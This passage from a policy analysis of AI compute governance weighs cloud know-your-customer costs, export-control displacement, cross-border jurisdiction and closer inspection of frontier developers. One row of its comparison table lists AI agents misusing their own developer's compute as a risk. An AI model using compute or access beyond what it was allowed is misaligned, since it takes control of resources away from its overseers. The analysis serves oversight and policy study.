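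Supporters of monitoring can reply that power over AI compute is already concentrated. Five companies own most of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, and they can close customers' accounts. Public rules could at least add a right of appeal. But a central monitoring body might see what customers of competing cloud providers are doing, which no single provider can.

Baker and colleagues accept that verification could centralise information and power, and they propose several guardrails:

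- Inspectors would oversee only large-scale computing.
- Confidentiality-preserving technology would let them check a claim without seeing the underlying data.
- The parties would thoroughly vet sensors and network taps and limit what they can do.
- If a verification mechanism could also be used for enforcement, several parties would have to approve any enforcement action.

For example, a chip might stop working only if a regulator, a court and a foreign partner all signed the order, so that no single official could shut down a rival's data centre. But any of the three could also protect a violator by refusing to sign. This guardrail would therefore work badly in a treaty where the United States and China both had to approve action against either of them.

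The approval rule also covers only enforcement, so a future government could misuse a register of AI customers without switching off any chips. Leaving detailed records with providers and deleting them after a fixed period would reduce that danger. Not building an off switch would also help, since counting chips and checking bills don't require one.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

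Commerce estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that its proposed rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. This range is too wide to be very useful, mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure assumes 20 companies would have to set up identity checks, and the high one assumes 1,837, including resellers. The average cost per company is about $13,500 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

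Commerce assumed that checking each new account would take 20 minutes and cost $39. Under its high assumptions, a company would also spend about $44,700 a year on fixed costs, such as updating the programme and certifying it to the government. The next table combines these figures but leaves out the extra cost of dealing with foreign resellers.

| New accounts a year | Fixed costs | Cost of checks | Total per account |
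|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $44,700 | $3,900 | $486 |
| 1,000 | $44,700 | $38,900 | $84 |
| 100,000 | $44,700 | $3.9 million | $39 |

In practice, a giant cloud's fixed costs would be higher than a small one's, but probably not a thousand times higher. The smallest company in the table pays about 12 times as much per account as the largest, which gives the big clouds an advantage. Small companies had reason to object, and they make up most of i2Coalition, the trade group that submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

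Commerce's figures may also be too low. Twenty minutes is a short time to find out who owns a foreign shell company. Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) notes that the estimate omits the economic effects of customers abandoning American services. Commerce also seems to have miscalculated the government's own costs. It lists 500 notifications, each taking two staff ten hours at $102.30 an hour, which comes to $1.02 million, but it gives the total as $409,200.

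Even so, $93,000 is only about the price of three H100s. A company that can host a frontier training run would hardly notice it, and a compute threshold would exempt most small companies. Commerce refused to exempt small companies in 2024 because hackers could use their services. That was reasonable for a rule about hacking, but a small web host can't supply 32,000 H100s for a training run.

Several industry groups wanted an alternative to identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes in which cloud providers follow good security practice to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) also says these have potential, if the government specifies what they must include and gives providers due process before withdrawing approval. Such programmes could stop hackers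 better than identity checks, but they would do little to find an unreported training run, which needn't involve any malicious traffic.

The November 2026 rule on remote access creates a bigger competition problem. In the five countries with stricter rules, US-owned data centres can avoid a licence that locally owned ones need. Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom* quotes an analyst at MBSB Research who expects sites serving large US clouds to cope better. He expects longer licensing and customer checks for sites that rely on Chinese AI customers or rent out chips through opaque arrangements. A local neocloud could easily lose business while it waits, so this preference for American companies probably helps the largest clouds more than a $39 identity check does.

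### Will customers go elsewhere?

Monitoring could fail if customers can move to places where nobody monitors them. The authority would then see less than before, and the companies that obeyed the rules would have lost business. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that the 2024 proposal would be ineffective and would make American clouds less competitive.

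Something similar has already happened with export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips rented them in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review. The November 2026 rule was meant to stop this. Latiff and Kok report in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that shares in two Malaysian data-centre infrastructure firms fell by nearly 20% on 17 November as investors reacted to the rule. Alibaba fell 5% and Tencent 3%, while SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, rose 7%. An analyst at Counterpoint Research predicted a severe short-term shortage of compute for Chinese technology companies and a long-term shift to Chinese alternatives.

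SMIC's rise fits the displacement argument, but Alibaba's fall suggests investors didn't expect switching to be easy. One day of share prices is weak evidence, and the region's data centres were already under scrutiny after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier. By 25 November, a property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, was saying that investors were more selective but still present, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

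The supply of chips is the main limit on how many customers wider monitoring could drive to other providers. A customer using 10,000 H100s can leave only if another provider has equivalent chips to spare. Moving to another foreign country wouldn't avoid the November rule, which applies everywhere outside the United States. Some Chinese customers could move to the United States instead. Chinese-made chips would also avoid the rule, but how much demand they can absorb depends on how many SMIC can make.

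The November rule also goes beyond monitoring by letting BIS refuse a licence. If a rule only required large customers to identify themselves, most would have little reason to leave, so monitoring alone would probably drive away fewer customers than the market's reaction suggests. Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification could let the United States replace sweeping export bans with checks on how buyers use the chips, which would bring some customers back. Welch and Fist similarly suggest that if a cloud customer can easily switch to a foreign provider, it may be better to keep serving it and retain some ability to observe it.

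Even a mild rule would drive some customers away, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to leave. The authority could therefore lose track of the few users it most wanted to find, even if the total compute it monitored barely changed.

### One country's rule in another country's building

Consider again the Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant. Malaysia has authority over the building and its operator, and China has authority over the tenant's parent. The United States claims authority over the chips because they are American products, even after the Malaysian company has bought them. (Lawyers dispute whether this authority extends to computing services.)

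Buying servers from a non-American builder doesn't avoid the US claim of jurisdiction. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule has no minimum share of American content, so US-origin chips remain covered even inside a foreign-made server.

BIS has no police powers in Malaysia, but it can refuse to license the next shipment of chips or put the operator on a trade blacklist. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve them, so Malaysia used its own authority to carry out an American decision.

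VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes China's foreign ministry accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promising "necessary measures" in response. If China forbade its companies to tell foreign data centres who owns them, a Malaysian operator would have to choose between its Chinese tenant and its supply of Nvidia chips.

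Governments also have to agree on who may hold the records. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers. Details of a Malaysian company's tenants could therefore end up with an American supplier, and BIS can request them from that supplier. The Stored Communications Act may not prevent this, because the restriction CDT describes applies to disclosure to a government, and here the data centre gives the information to a private company.

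I would prefer the host country's regulator to hold the records and tell BIS only whether covered customers exceed the limit. Malaysia already plans to collect figures on chip imports and power use. But its regulator might not check very carefully, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the country's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026. Letting American auditors check a random sample of the regulator's answers would reduce this problem without giving BIS every tenant's name.

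### Inspecting a few developers more closely

Governments could inspect the largest developers much more thoroughly instead of extending monitoring to cloud providers and chip sellers. Evaluators would work inside each company all year, with access to its unreleased models, training records and staff. These inspections would catch different problems from those that wider monitoring would catch.

| Problem | Closer inspection of the largest developers | Wider monitoring |
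|---|---|---|
| A developer misreports a safety test | Good chance with full access | Almost none |
| A known developer hides a training run | Fair chance, if staff or records reveal it | Fair chance, if its bills or chip counts don't add up |
| A developer never registers | None | Fair chance, if it rents openly or bought traceable chips |
| A company smuggles chips | None | Some chance |
| AI agents misuse their own developer's compute | Best chance | Little, apart from outside security logs |

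Inspecting developers more closely would probably be cheap. Placing 20 evaluators at each of five developers would cost $40 million a year if each evaluator cost $400,000, including overheads. These figures are assumptions, not an official estimate. The total is less than 1% of the yearly revenue of any one developer that the FRONTIER Act would class as "very large". The evaluators would see far more sensitive information than a cloud bill contains, but only from five companies, and no hospital or university would have to share anything.

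METR, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves support closer inspection of developers. Wider monitoring is supported mostly by researchers, such as Heim and colleagues, and by members of Congress worried about China. Welch and Fist say that Microsoft has also suggested know-your-customer checks. Cloud companies like Microsoft would bear the cost of these checks, but Microsoft can afford them much more easily than its smaller competitors can.

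CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, doubted that identity checks would work and warned about their effects on privacy, security and competitiveness. Welch and Fist, who support the checks, admit that a customer who can pay for a frontier run could also pay for false documents and shell companies. Inspecting a few known developers avoids that problem but misses any developer who hasn't come forward.

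### A university with 500 H100s

Suppose a university buys 500 H100s for its researchers. The chips cost about $15 million, fit in 63 servers and draw about 640 kilowatts. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s each, they could perform 10^22 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^24 in 58 days, but would need almost 16 years to perform 10^26. The university's monitoring obligations would therefore depend mostly on where the compute threshold is set.

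| Rule or proposal | Covered? | What the university would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: 16 H100s | Yes | Declare the cluster and accept inspectors |
| Miotti and colleagues: 10^17 FLOP/s | Yes, at 5 × 10^17 | Obtain a licence |
| EU energy rules: 500 kilowatts | Yes, if it is in the EU | Report its floor area, power and electricity use |
| November 2026 rule on remote access: 12,000,000 TPP | No, at 7,916,000 | Nothing, unless it links its cluster with others |
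| A register starting at 1,000 H100s | No | Nothing |
| Baker and colleagues: thousands of chips for months | No | Nothing |

The strictest proposal would disrupt ordinary research. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve any training run that used the whole cluster for more than 14 hours. Runs longer than 58 days would be illegal without an exception.

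Because of its location, a university in Thailand would need a US licence to import the chips, however few it bought. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule for purchases of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That exception would probably have covered this university. If three universities each linked 500 H100s into a shared research network, a Chinese company with access to just over half the network would exceed the November rule's limit.

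The monitoring method also affects the burden. A chip registry would require the university to list 500 serial numbers and, at the failure rate in one study of Nvidia hardware, report about two broken chips a year. Remote location checks would require little work once the university had set them up.

Know-your-customer checks would be more burdensome. The 2024 proposal covered free computing services as well as paid ones, so a US university that gave accounts to researchers abroad might have counted as a cloud provider. Checking 200 of these researchers would take about 67 hours. Based on Commerce's figures, the whole programme would cost between $16,000 and $53,000 in a year with 200 new accounts.

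Verifying the university's workloads would be much worse. Students constantly run new programs, and a power monitor that recognises only approved work would flag these programs. Under Shavit's protocol, students would have to keep their training data, settings and checkpoints in case an inspector picked one of their chips. Limiting fast connections to groups of 128 chips would avoid both problems, but it would split the cluster into four parts. The university may have bought 500 chips together so that one large simulation could use them all.
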